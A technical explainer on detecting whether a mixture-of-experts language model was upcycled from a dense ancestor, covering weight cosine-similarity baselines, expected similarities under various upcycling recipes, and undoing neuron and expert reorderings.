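# Detecting sparse upcycling and expert reordering in mixture-of-experts weights

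## Mixture-of-experts models, upcycling and similarity between weights

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only some of its weights to process each piece of text. Developers can train such a model from random weights, or they can build it from an ordinary model that is already trained by copying parts of that model several times and training the copies further, which is called sparse upcycling. The copies diverge during this further training, but they often stay similar enough that comparing weights shows where they came from. An outsider with access to the weights can therefore sometimes detect that a model its developer presents as new was built from an older one, the ancestor. This matters for ownership and licensing, and for any rule that depends on how much computation went into a model, because the total includes the ancestor's training.

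### The gated feed-forward network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer.

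The original transformer's feed-forward network had two weight matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with three, in which one branch of the network acts as a gate on another. Several of them predicted text better at the same size and cost. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". One of these versions, SwiGLU, went on to become the choice of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. In the notation of Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, the gated network computes

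FFN(x) = W_down (W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x))

Here x is the token's vector. The matrices W_up and W_gate each turn it into a longer vector. The network applies Act, a fixed nonlinear function, to each entry of W_gate's output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_down brings the product back to the original length. In Mistral 7B, a dense model, x has 4,096 entries and the longer vectors have 14,336.

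Each of those 14,336 positions is a neuron. Lo and colleagues define neuron i as row i of W_up, row i of W_gate and column i of W_down. The two rows determine how strongly the neuron responds to x, and the neuron adds its column, scaled by that strength, to the output. The output is the sum of these contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the neurons does not change what the network computes, provided each neuron's two rows and column move together.

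The feed-forward networks hold most of a model's weights. In Mistral 7B, each of the 32 layers has three feed-forward matrices, each with 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 58.7 million. Together these matrices hold 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 7 billion weights.

### The MoE layer and its router

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that decides which of them process each token. The router is a small matrix with one row of weights per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, discards the rest, and turns the survivors into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function. Its output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

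y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x), with G(x) = Softmax(TopK(router scores))

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard example, Mixtral 8x7B, which has the dimensions of Mistral 7B but puts eight experts in every layer and uses two of them per token. If the two highest scores for a token are 2 and 1, the softmax weights the first expert's output by 0.73 and the second's by 0.27, and the other six experts are not used. Mixtral has 47 billion weights, of which any one token uses 13 billion. The total is less than 56 billion (eight times seven) because only the feed-forward networks exist in eight versions, while the attention parts and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) exist once.

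The word "expert" is slightly misleading. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialize in subjects and found no obvious pattern. The router sent biology and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. The numbering of the experts is also arbitrary, since swapping experts 3 and 5 along with their router rows does not change any output.

### Plain upcycling

*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of starting an MoE model from a dense one. The paper applied it to T5, a family of language models from Google, and to image-recognition transformers. The recipe for the language models is as follows.

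1. Take the saved weights of a trained dense model. The new model has the same number of layers, and the layers have the same shape.
2. Choose which feed-forward networks to replace. Komatsuzaki and colleagues replaced every other one, starting with the second layer.
3. Copy each chosen network N times, once for each expert. They used 32 experts.
4. Give each new MoE layer a router with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The dense model has no router to copy.
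5. Carry over everything else unchanged: attention, normalization layers, embeddings, the output layer and the remaining feed-forward networks.
6. Continue training with the old batch size, picking up the learning-rate schedule where the dense model left off.

The smallest of the T5 models grew from 248 million weights to 2 billion in this way, and the largest from 2.85 billion to 26 billion.

Right after copying, every expert computes the same function, so the router's choice of experts hardly matters. If the routing weights sum to 1, as in Mixtral, the layer's output is exactly the same as the old network's. Komatsuzaki and colleagues still saw quality drop at first, though it recovered with further training. In part of their model, each expert selected its tokens instead of each token selecting its experts, so some tokens went to several experts and some to none. The routing weights in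 their language models also did not have to sum to 1.

The copies then separate because the router sends them different tokens. Two identical experts with identical inputs and routing weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. A random router prevents this from the first step onward. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes how routing and noise in the data gradually turn the copies into different networks in a more recent upcycled model. Nothing in the procedure explicitly pushes an expert away from its starting point, so how far it moves depends on the further training.

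Developers upcycle mainly to save computation. In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' experiments, gaining a percentage point on a standard test took one image model 58% more training time if it stayed dense and 13% more if it was upcycled. The upcycled T5 Base and T5 Large models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after 55% and 46% extra training. An MoE language model that started from random weights needed about 120% of the dense model's original training computation to catch up with the upcycled one. However, Komatsuzaki and colleagues thought that starting from random weights might be better for a developer with much more computation than the dense model's training took.

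Upcycling is now routine enough that Megatron Core, a widely used library for training large models, has built-in support for it, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). *Marco-MoE* (2026) presents a family of open multilingual models built this way, and criticizes plain copying because it hinders the experts from becoming different. *SPRI* (2026) summarizes newer recipes that try to make the experts less alike by adding noise to the copies or re-initializing part of them. These changes suit developers but make upcycling harder to detect, because experts that differ more from the start carry less evidence of where they came from.

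### Cosine similarity and its null baseline

The usual measure of resemblance between two weight matrices of the same shape is cosine similarity. Write out the entries of each matrix as one long list, a and b, in the same order. Then

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of the list as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying a matrix by a positive constant changes nothing, which is convenient because some recipes, *SpikingBrain*'s among them, rescale the copied weights.

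Two cosine similarities matter for upcycling. Source similarity compares an expert's weights with the ancestor's feed-forward weights in the same layer, and sibling similarity compares two experts in one layer. Plain copying sets both to 1. If training then adds a vector orthogonal to the expert's original weights and r times as long, source similarity falls to 1/√(1 + r²). The similarity is still 0.89 when the added vector is half as long as the original weights and 0.71 when it is equally long, so an expert can change a lot and remain recognizable.

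How recognizable a match is depends on the null baseline, the similarity that two unrelated matrices show by chance. Suppose all entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The numerator of the cosine is then a sum of n products, and the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, explains why such a sum very probably stays near the order of √n instead of growing in proportion to n. Its standard deviation here is σ²√n. The denominator is the product of the two lengths, each close to σ√n, so it is about σ²n. The cosine of unrelated matrices therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

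For large matrices this is tiny. The figures below apply the formula to Mixtral's dimensions.

| What is compared | Entries (n) | Standard deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One row of one neuron | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| One layer's router | 32,768 | 0.0055 |
| One matrix of one expert | 58,720,256 | 0.00013 |
| All three matrices of one expert | 176,160,768 | 0.000075 |

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and sets its threshold at three standard deviations, a range that includes more than 99.7% of random pairs. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, the threshold is about 0.0004. Lo and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.6 between Mixtral's experts and Mistral 7B, which is about 4,600 standard deviations from zero.

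The threshold is unreliable for trained weights because they are not random noise. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B, a dense model from Meta, with four models of the same size that had been trained from scratch by other groups or in other training runs. The similarities across all the weights were between 0.0095 and 0.0151. These values are close to zero, but the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.000012 for 7 billion weights, which puts them around 800 standard deviations or more above zero. An inspector who relied on the formula would have wrongly concluded that all four models were related to LLaMA-7B.

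A shared average can produce such a result. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the 1/√n rule for independent entries with mean zero. If the entries of both matrices instead have the same small positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the products no longer cancel, and the expected cosine is μ²/(μ² + σ²) however large the matrices are. A mean of one tenth of the standard deviation is enough to produce a cosine of about 0.01. Training can also raise the cosine by giving the weights structure. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) describes how the spectrum of a weight matrix (roughly, how its strength spreads over different directions) follows a known random pattern at the start of training and often develops a heavy tail later, so that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. If the strong directions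 of two unrelated models happen to overlap, their cosine will be higher than the 1/√n rule predicts.

So the baseline has to come from real weights as well. The simplest baseline is the similarity between the same matrices in pairs of models known to be unrelated, ideally with the same architecture. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, offer another that needs no third model. They randomly shuffle the neurons of one of the two models, recompute the similarity, and repeat. Shuffling keeps every weight, so the average and spectrum stay the same, but it destroys any neuron-by-neuron correspondence with the other model. If the two models were initialized independently, the unshuffled pair has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 shuffled pairs.

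The choice of baseline hardly matters for close relatives, such as the ten descendants of LLaMA-7B that Zeng and colleagues examined, which all scored above 0.995. It does matter when long further training has reduced a model's similarity to a few hundredths.

All of this assumes the two lists are in the same order. Lo and colleagues point out that two experts with similar neurons in different orders will look far less alike than they are. An inspector can search for the order that gives the best match, but then needs a higher baseline, because the search also finds chance matches between unrelated neurons.

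### The inspector's two questions

An inspector first needs to know whether the model derives from one that the developer has not declared. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) asks whether model A derives from model B or was trained independently, and notes that the distinction matters most where an organization claims independent development. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their starting weights were drawn at random separately, even if the models learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits the detection of upcycling because an upcycled model inherits weights. Source similarity can reveal an undeclared ancestor only when the inspector has a candidate to compare with. Sibling similarity needs no candidate, since experts that began as separate random draws should not be much more similar to each other than the baseline.

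The inspector also needs to know how much training the ancestor had already received. Suppose a developer upcycles T5 Base with 55% extra training, as Komatsuzaki and colleagues did, and reports only the extra part. The report then covers about a third of the model's total training. Weight similarity is a poor guide to the rest, because Zeng and colleagues found that the direction of a model's weights barely changes once pretraining has converged. An expert may therefore look about as similar to a late checkpoint of the ancestor as to the final one. The inspector can't assume that the ancestor had finished training, either. When Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled an image model from earlier and later checkpoints, the gain over continued dense training was fairly consistent, so a developer has no strong reason to finish training before upcycling. The inspector has to identify the ancestor,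 and the checkpoint if possible, and then use other records to find out how much training it had received.

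## What each upcycling recipe leaves in the weights before further training

The recipe determines how closely each expert resembles its ancestor at step zero, when the developer has assembled the MoE model but not yet trained it further. This initial resemblance partly determines how similar the two are at the end of training. Except where credited to a paper, the similarities below are new calculations from the published recipes, which assume that weights average close to zero and that random draws are independent of everything else.

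### Copies with noise or redrawn neurons

Plain copies start with source similarity and sibling similarity both at 1. A mild variation adds random noise to each copy, as *Dirichlet-Prior Shaping* (2025) does in a model with four experts. The formula for drift during training also applies to this noise. If the noise has s times the standard deviation of the weights, source similarity is 1/√(1 + s²) and sibling similarity is 1/(1 + s²). At s = 0.5, sibling similarity is 0.80.

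Drop-Upcycling replaces part of each copy entirely. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, developed it because upcycled models improve quickly at first but then learn more slowly than models trained from scratch. The recipe has four steps:

1. Copy the ancestor's feed-forward network into every expert.
2. For each expert separately, pick a random share r of the neurons.
3. Delete the picked neurons' rows in the gate and up matrices and their columns in the down matrix.
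4. Fill the gaps with draws from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of the deleted weights.

Source similarity is about 1 − r, which follows from the definition of the cosine. Suppose an expert has n weights with standard deviation σ. The kept weights equal the ancestor's, so they contribute (1 − r)nσ² to the numerator. The redrawn weights are unrelated to the ancestor's, so their products sum to about 0. They have the same scale as the weights they replaced, so the expert has the same norm as the ancestor's network and the denominator is nσ².

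A neuron contributes to the similarity between two siblings only if both experts kept it. The experts' picks are independent, so the probability of this is (1 − r)², and sibling similarity is about the same. Nakamura and colleagues also give (1 − r)² as the expected overlap between two experts. At r = 0.5, similarity is about 0.5 between an expert and its parent and 0.25 between siblings. In a network with Mixtral's 14,336 neurons, each expert then keeps 7,168, and two experts share about 3,584, with a standard deviation of about 30, so sibling similarity hardly varies from pair to pair.

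This result assumes that the new weights have the same standard deviation as the old ones. If their standard deviation is q times as large, source similarity becomes (1 − r)/√(1 − r + rq²). At r = 0.5, raising q from 1 to 2 lowers the similarity from 0.5 to 0.32, even though the expert still contains the same number of the ancestor's neurons.

An average of 0.5 also does not show how similarity varies between neurons. When each neuron is compared with the ancestor separately, half have a similarity of exactly 1. The rest are near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.009 for neurons of Mixtral's size (12,288 weights each). A plain copy that has drifted during training can also have a source similarity of 0.5, but its neurons will all be near 0.5 if training changed them about equally. An inspector can tell the two cases apart by plotting each neuron's similarity, and can estimate r from the sizes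 of the groups.

The two groups appear only if the developer redraws whole neurons. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a recipe that redraws each weight with probability 0.55. The average similarities follow the same formulas, 0.45 for the source and 0.20 for siblings, but every neuron has a similarity to the source of about 0.45. The model also has a shared expert, which processes every token in addition to the experts the router picks and starts as an unchanged copy of the ancestor's network. Its similarity to the ancestor is therefore 1 at step zero, however much the developer alters the other experts.

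Sibling similarity is the square of source similarity whenever the experts deviate from the ancestor independently of each other, as they do with noise, redrawn neurons and redrawn weights. An inspector without a candidate ancestor can therefore take the square root of sibling similarity to estimate how similar the experts are to the unknown ancestor. Averaging the experts weight by weight partly cancels independent deviations. With eight experts and r = 0.5, the average has a similarity of 0.85 to the ancestor, compared with 0.5 for a single expert. The squaring rule does not cover *SPRI*, which makes experts differ by using parts of the ancestor's own weights instead of random numbers. It separates those parts by singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into simpler ones.

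A developer could also copy the ancestor into some experts and start the rest from random weights. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than copying the ancestor into all of them. In such a model, the copied experts score 1 against the ancestor and the random ones score 0, so an inspector should look at experts individually before averaging over a layer.

### Small experts cut from a large network

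Many MoE models use fine-grained experts, which are much narrower than an ordinary feed-forward network, and activate more of them per token. The ancestor's network doesn't fit into such an expert, so the developer has to cut it up. A simple method is to cut it into eight slices, copy each slice eight times to make 64 experts, and use eight experts per token to keep the computation the same. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) found that a model made this way started with a very high error and did not recover to the ancestor's level. A random router may pick three copies of one slice and none of another, so the chosen experts no longer add up to the old network. The routing weights also shrink the output by a factor of up to 64.

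He and colleagues solve the first problem with virtual groups. The eight experts that together make up one complete network share a router row, and each of the eight complete sets has its own random row. Experts with the same row get the same score, so the eight highest-scoring experts are always one complete set. To restore the size of the output, they multiply the expert weights by the cube root of 64, which is 4. This weight scaling leaves cosine similarities unchanged. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists both techniques among the library's upcycling features.

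In a model built this way, each expert has a similarity of 1 to one slice of the ancestor and about 0 to the other seven. It is identical to seven of its 63 siblings and shares no neurons with the other 56. The average sibling similarity is therefore only 0.11, so clusters of identical experts are a better signal than the average. The scheme is also visible in the router at step zero, which has only eight different rows, each repeated eight times. No two experts share both a row and a slice.

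*Marco-MoE* combines slicing with Drop-Upcycling. Its models are built from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a dense model with 3,072 neurons per feed-forward network. Marco-Nano has 232 experts of 384 neurons, so each dense network yields eight slices. Marco-Mini has 256 experts of 768 neurons, which gives four slices. If the developers made equally many copies of each slice and redrew half of the neurons in each copy, an expert in Marco-Mini has a similarity of 0.5 to its original slice, 0.25 to the 63 other copies of that slice and about 0 to the remaining 192 experts. Its average similarity to the other 255 experts is 0.06. The router's weights all start at zero, so they contain no information about the slices.

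Published results conflict on whether this combination works. In *DivMoE*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) upcycled the dense model Qwen3-1.7B in several ways and trained each version on 500 billion tokens. Drop-Upcycling averaged 50.2% on 15 benchmarks with full-size experts but 23.2% with fine-grained ones, about the same as a model that started from random weights (22.2%). Lou, Yang and colleagues blame cutting all the small experts from a single ancestor, but the scheme of He and colleagues also does this and reached 51.1% in the same test. The Marco-MoE models, made by using slicing with Drop-Upcycling, beat others of similar size. An inspector therefore can't rule out the combination by assuming it wouldn't have worked.

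### Shuffled slices and random subsets

In all of these recipes, the surviving neurons stay in the ancestor's order. Qwen2-57B-A14B, an MoE model from Alibaba with 64 routed and eight shared experts per layer, is harder to trace. Its ancestor is the dense model Qwen2-7B, which has 18,944 neurons per feed-forward network. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, describe the procedure:

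1. Make enough copies of the network to supply all the experts.
2. Shuffle the neurons within each copy.
3. Cut experts of 2,560 neurons from the copies and discard what is left over. Seven experts fit into one copy, with 1,024 neurons to spare.
4. Redraw 50% of each expert's parameters at random.

A position-by-position comparison with the ancestor gives a similarity of about 0 because almost no neuron is still in its old place, so an inspector has to compare each of the expert's neurons with all 18,944 of the ancestor's. The report does not specify whether step 4 redraws whole neurons or single weights. If it redraws whole neurons, 1,280 of the expert's 2,560 neurons have an exact match in the ancestor and the rest have none. If it redraws single weights, all 2,560 have a match with a similarity of about 0.5, provided the new weights have the old scale. Either kind of match is easy to see,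 since the best of 18,944 chance matches for a neuron of this size is only about 0.04. In both cases, the source similarity of the whole expert is about 0.5 once its neurons are back in order.

Two sibling experts cut from the same copy share no neurons. Two from different copies share about 346 of their 2,560 neurons before step 4, but their average similarity after step 4 is only about 0.034, even if the inspector pairs the shared neurons correctly. That average isn't evidence of a common origin, because picking the best partner for every neuron gives an average of about 0.03 between unrelated experts too. An inspector without a candidate ancestor can still find signs of a common origin, but only by comparing neurons individually. If step 4 redraws whole neurons, about 86 survive in both experts and match exactly. If it redraws single weights, the 346 shared neurons have a similarity of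 about 0.25.

Yang and colleagues shuffled and redrew weights to make the experts more diverse. When He and colleagues tried both steps on a model with 2 billion weights, they found no improvement, but they lacked the computing power to test a larger model.

*Mamoda2.5* (2026), a model that handles images and video as well as text, builds each of its 128 experts from 1,024 random neurons of an ancestor with 14,336, without redrawing any weights. Every expert neuron therefore has an exact match in the ancestor. Two experts share about 73 neurons on average, so their similarity after matching is 0.07. Together, the experts include almost every neuron of the ancestor, with only about one expected to be left out.

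### A dense network split without duplication

Some developers divide a dense network among the experts without copying it, so the MoE model is as large as the original but uses only part of its weights for each token. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B in *LLaMA-MoE*. They compared several ways of assigning neurons to 8 or 16 experts and found that random assignment without sharing worked better than the alternatives, which included clustering similar neurons and letting experts share important ones.

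*DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) freezes the dense weights and uses an optimization procedure to learn which neurons to group into each expert and how to route tokens to the experts. Each neuron goes to exactly one expert, and each expert gets exactly 128 neurons, so Qwen2.5-7B becomes a model with 148 experts per layer. An inspector can recover the assignment without searching through possible assignments, because every neuron has exactly one perfect match in the ancestor. For Qwen2.5-7B, comparing each neuron in a layer with each of the ancestor's takes 18,944², or about 359 million, comparisons.

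Comparing sibling experts does not reveal upcycling when a dense network was split into experts, even though all of the experts' weights are inherited from it. No two experts share a neuron, so they are no more similar than two arbitrary groups of neurons from one dense network.

*ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the neurons that are active on most tasks into a shared expert and groups the others by the tasks that activate them. It then sets each expert's router row to the average of its neurons' gate rows. At step zero, an inspector can identify this recipe from the router without a candidate ancestor, because each expert's router row has a cosine of 1 with the average of the gate rows inside that expert.

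### Experts from several dense models

The experts can also come from different models. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) makes several copies of one dense model and trains each separately, for instance on mathematics or code. It then uses the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts and averages the remaining weights, such as attention.

Each expert has a similarity of 1 to its own branch, but an outsider may have access only to the original model. If training moved each branch by t times the length of the original weights, in directions unrelated to the original and to each other, the experts' similarities to the original and to each other follow the formulas for added noise, with t in place of s. This movement can be small, since Zeng and colleagues measured similarities above 0.995 between LLaMA-7B and the descendants they tested. Experts taken from two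 models that close to their original would typically have a similarity of about 0.99 to each other, so they would be hard to distinguish from plain copies by average similarity alone.

Lou and colleagues average the weights outside the experts across the original model and four specialists, which makes those weights better evidence of the original than the experts are. If the specialists moved in unrelated directions, the average is only two fifths as far from the original as each specialist is. The recipe also splits each specialist's feed-forward networks in two, giving eight experts. The two halves from one specialist share no neurons, but the same half from different specialists is very similar, so clustering experts by similarity groups them by half rather than by specialty.

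Nakamura and colleagues built a comparison model from four dense models and used each one's feed-forward networks twice, so its eight experts form four identical pairs. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* takes its experts from successive checkpoints of a single training run and merges some of them to create more. Later checkpoints include the changes from earlier ones, so the experts are more similar to each other than one would expect from squaring their similarity to the source.

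All of these methods need compatible dense models. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging the weights outside the feed-forward networks requires models with the same architecture. An inspector who has found one parent can therefore limit the search for the others to models with that architecture.

### Experts duplicated from a smaller MoE model

Similar siblings do not prove that a model has a dense ancestor. Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Upcycling*, enlarge a model that is already an MoE. In their main experiment they trained a model with 32 experts per layer on 380 billion tokens, increased the number to 64 and continued training. The method works as follows:

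1. Decide how many copies of each expert to make. The simplest choice is two of each, but Dwivedi and colleagues got better results by giving more copies to experts whose weights had a larger influence on the model's error, measured by the size of the gradient.
2. Copy the experts' weights exactly.
3. Copy each expert's router row as well.
4. Add a little noise to the router biases of the new copies (constants added to the experts' scores), so that the copies don't always get the same tokens.

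With two copies of each of the smaller model's 32 experts, the 64 experts form 32 identical pairs. Experts from different pairs are as similar as they were in the smaller model, which is close to the null baseline if the developer trained that model from scratch. In that case, the average sibling similarity is only about 0.016 (1/63). Uneven copying produces clusters of different sizes.

Virtual groups also produce clusters of identical experts, but at step zero the copies of a slice have different router rows, whereas copies of an expert from a smaller MoE model have the same one. If experts are similar even across clusters, there is probably a dense ancestor further back. For models that use a very small share of their experts per token, Dwivedi and colleagues suggest upcycling a dense model into a moderately sized MoE model, then duplicating the experts in several rounds. Comparing the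 final model with the intermediate one would then reveal only the most recent ancestor.

Developers who enlarge an MoE model have little reason to alter the copies. Dwivedi and colleagues tried adding noise, redrawing neurons and other changes, but none lowered the model's error more than trivially compared with exact duplication.

### Expected similarities by recipe

The table lists the values calculated at step zero. An entry of 0 stands for the null baseline, and "matched" means the inspector has first paired each neuron with its counterpart.

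| Recipe | Source similarity | Sibling similarity | Comparison that reveals the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 1 | 1 | Each expert with the ancestor's network in the same layer |
| Copies plus noise of relative strength s | 1/√(1 + s²) | 1/(1 + s²) | The same, or the average of all experts with the ancestor |
| Drop-Upcycling, share r of neurons redrawn | 1 − r | (1 − r)² | Neuron by neuron in the same positions, looking for two groups |
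| Share r of single weights redrawn | 1 − r | (1 − r)² | Each expert with the ancestor, starting with any shared expert |
| Virtual groups, 8 slices copied 8 times | 1 to its own slice | 1 for 7 siblings, 0 for 56 | Each expert with each of the 8 slices |
| Slices plus Drop-Upcycling | 1 − r to its own slice | (1 − r)² for the same slice, otherwise 0 | Neuron by neuron with each slice |
| Qwen2's shuffled and half-redrawn slices | 0, or 0.5 matched | 0, or at most 0.034 matched | Each neuron with all of the ancestor's neurons |
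| Mamoda2.5's random subsets | 1 matched | 0.07 matched | Each neuron with all of the ancestor's neurons |
| Dense network split without duplication | 1 matched | 0 | Each neuron with all of the ancestor's neurons |
| Separately trained branches, each moved by t | 1/√(1 + t²) to the original, 1 to its own branch | 1/(1 + t²) | Averaged attention weights with the original, experts with candidate branches |
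| Experts duplicated from a smaller MoE model | 1 to one expert of that model | 1 between copies, otherwise as in that model | Each expert and router row with those of the smaller model |

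## Undoing reordering and matching experts to a dense ancestor

A developer can shuffle neurons while building the experts, as in the Qwen2 recipe, or after training. An inspector can usually undo the shuffling, because only a few kinds of rearrangement preserve the outputs and standard algorithms can find the best order exactly.

### Rearrangements that preserve the outputs

Zhu and colleagues write a reordering of an expert's neurons as (πG, πU, Dπᵀ), where G, U and D are the gate, up and down matrices. The permutation matrix π has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. An expert of Mixtral's size has 14,336 neurons, which can be ordered in 14,336! ways, far too many to try one by one.

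The same matching procedure works whether the developer shuffles the neurons before further training, as in Qwen2, or just before release. Zhu and colleagues point out that standard training methods treat all neurons alike, so shuffling a network and then training it gives the same result as training it and then shuffling. The exceptions are methods that depend on a neuron's position, such as setting a different learning rate for each neuron.

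Reordering a layer's experts also reorders their router rows and any biases the router adds to their scores. Eight experts have 40,320 possible orders per layer.

A developer can also add the same vector c to every router row. This changes every expert's score for a token x by the same amount, c·x, so the same experts still score highest. The softmax weights also stay the same, because the factor e^(c·x) cancels from the numerator and denominator. If two experts have scores of 2 and 1, adding 5 gives 7 and 6, and the weights are still 0.73 and 0.27. An inspector comparing two routers can remove this shift by subtracting each router's average row from all of its rows.

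This does not work for every router. *Mamoda2.5* passes each score separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and then divides by the sum over the chosen experts. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but adding 5 to both scores makes the weights almost exactly 0.50 each. Because a common shift changes the outputs of such a model, the average router row carries information and the inspector should keep it.

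Gated experts also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's up row by a number and dividing its down column by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. A developer could use this to disrupt a comparison of whole neurons. Scaling each neuron's gate row, up row and down column separately to length 1 before the comparison removes the effect of any positive factor. A negative factor also flips the signs of both the up row and the down column, which the inspector can check for.

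### The theorem on router symmetries

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that, under certain conditions, expert reordering and the common shift are the only symmetries of the routing mechanism. They first considered layers in which every expert processes every token. Suppose two such layers compute the same function and each meets two conditions:

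1. No two of its experts compute the same function.
2. The differences between pairs of its router rows are all different from one another.

Then the two layers have the same number of experts, and one can be turned into the other by reordering the experts and adding the same vector to every router row and the same number to every router bias. The matched experts compute the same function, though their neurons may still be in different orders.

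In the proof, writing the softmax weights as fractions and multiplying both sides by the denominators gives a sum of exponentials that equals zero, with each exponential multiplied by the difference between an expert from one layer and an expert from the other. Exponentials with truly different exponents cannot cancel, so the differences multiplying them must be zero, and each expert must equal its counterpart.

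The usual case, in which the router picks k experts per token, needs stronger conditions. Any two experts must differ on inputs arbitrarily close to every input, and the differences between consecutive router rows must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The conclusion is also weaker. Matched experts have to agree only on inputs for which the router selects them, because their behavior on other inputs never affects the output.

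Tran and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without linear independence. A layer has four experts, uses two per token and receives a single number x. Its router scores are −2x, −x, x and 2x. For negative x the router picks the first two experts, and for positive x the last two. Changing the scores to −3x, −2x, 2x and 3x leaves the selections and the weights the same. The first two scores have shifted by −x and the last two by +x, so this is not a common shift. The weights stay the same only because experts from different pairs are never active together. Tran and colleagues note that in real models the token vector usually has far more entries than there are experts, so the router rows generally meet the condition.

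The theorem excludes k = 1 because that case has an additional symmetry. When each token goes to one expert and the softmax weight is always 1, multiplying all router rows and biases by the same positive number does not change the output. The proof also relies on ReLU experts, which are piecewise linear, so it does not formally cover the SwiGLU experts of models such as Qwen's. The converse, that reordering and shifting preserve the outputs, holds for any kind of expert.

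Plain upcycling violates the first condition at step zero because all the experts are copies of one network, which *Router Upcycling* (2025) writes as E₁ = E₂ = … = Eₙ = Dense FFN. At that point, a developer could reorder the router rows without moving the experts. Some recipes also violate the second condition. The virtual groups described earlier repeat router rows, and *Marco-MoE* starts with an all-zero router.

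This failure does not matter to the inspector, because the order of identical experts carries no information. Once training has separated the experts and their router rows, the conditions normally hold again. By the theorem, the order of the experts is then the only thing to undo in the router, apart from the common shift.

### When expert order matters

If every expert comes from the same dense network, renumbering the experts does not hide their origin. The inspector compares each expert with that network and gets a list of similarities. Renumbering changes the order of the list but not its values, so the average, the range and the number of experts above any threshold stay the same.

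Sibling similarities behave in the same way. Suppose the similarity is 0.4 between experts 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.2 between 2 and 3. If the developer swaps experts 1 and 3, the 0.4 moves to experts 2 and 3, and the 0.2 moves to experts 1 and 2. In general, a sibling table S becomes PSPᵀ, where P is the permutation matrix of the new order. The rows and columns move, but the table contains the same numbers and clusters.

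Expert order matters when the experts come from several separately trained dense models (branches), as in Branch-Train-MiX. An inspector with candidates for those models must match each expert to the one it came from. If the developer has renumbered the experts, comparing expert 1 with branch 1 may give a similarity well below that of the true match, or close to the baseline if the branches had drifted far apart.

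Slices cause the same difficulty. An inspector who compares an expert only with the wrong slice will find no resemblance at all.

The third case is a comparison between two MoE models, for example when a developer has continued training someone else's MoE model or duplicated its experts. Both models have a router, and either developer may have renumbered the experts.

### Comparing experts before their neurons are in order

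The inspector has to match experts before matching their neurons, but the experts cannot be compared position by position while their neurons are still shuffled. Tran and colleagues solve this with Gram matrices. Let A be a matrix with one row per neuron, such as an expert's up matrix. Reordering the neurons turns A into PA, and a permutation matrix satisfies PᵀP = I, so

(PA)ᵀ(PA) = AᵀPᵀPA = AᵀA

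Each entry of AᵀA is the dot product of two columns of A, which is a sum over all neurons, so it does not depend on the order of the neurons. For the down matrix, which has one column per neuron, the corresponding product is W_down W_downᵀ. In Mixtral, all of these Gram matrices are 4,096 × 4,096.

Tran and colleagues measure how different two experts are by the distance between their Gram matrices, combining the first-layer and second-layer matrices (their experts have no separate gate matrix). Cosine similarity is safer because some recipes rescale the copied weights, but it can be high even for unrelated matrices. The diagonal entries of a Gram matrix are sums of squares, so they are large and positive even for random weights. If an expert has h neurons and token vectors have d entries, the Gram matrices of two unrelated random matrices have a cosine similarity of about h/(h + d). For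 Mixtral's dimensions that is 0.78, which could easily be mistaken for a close relationship.

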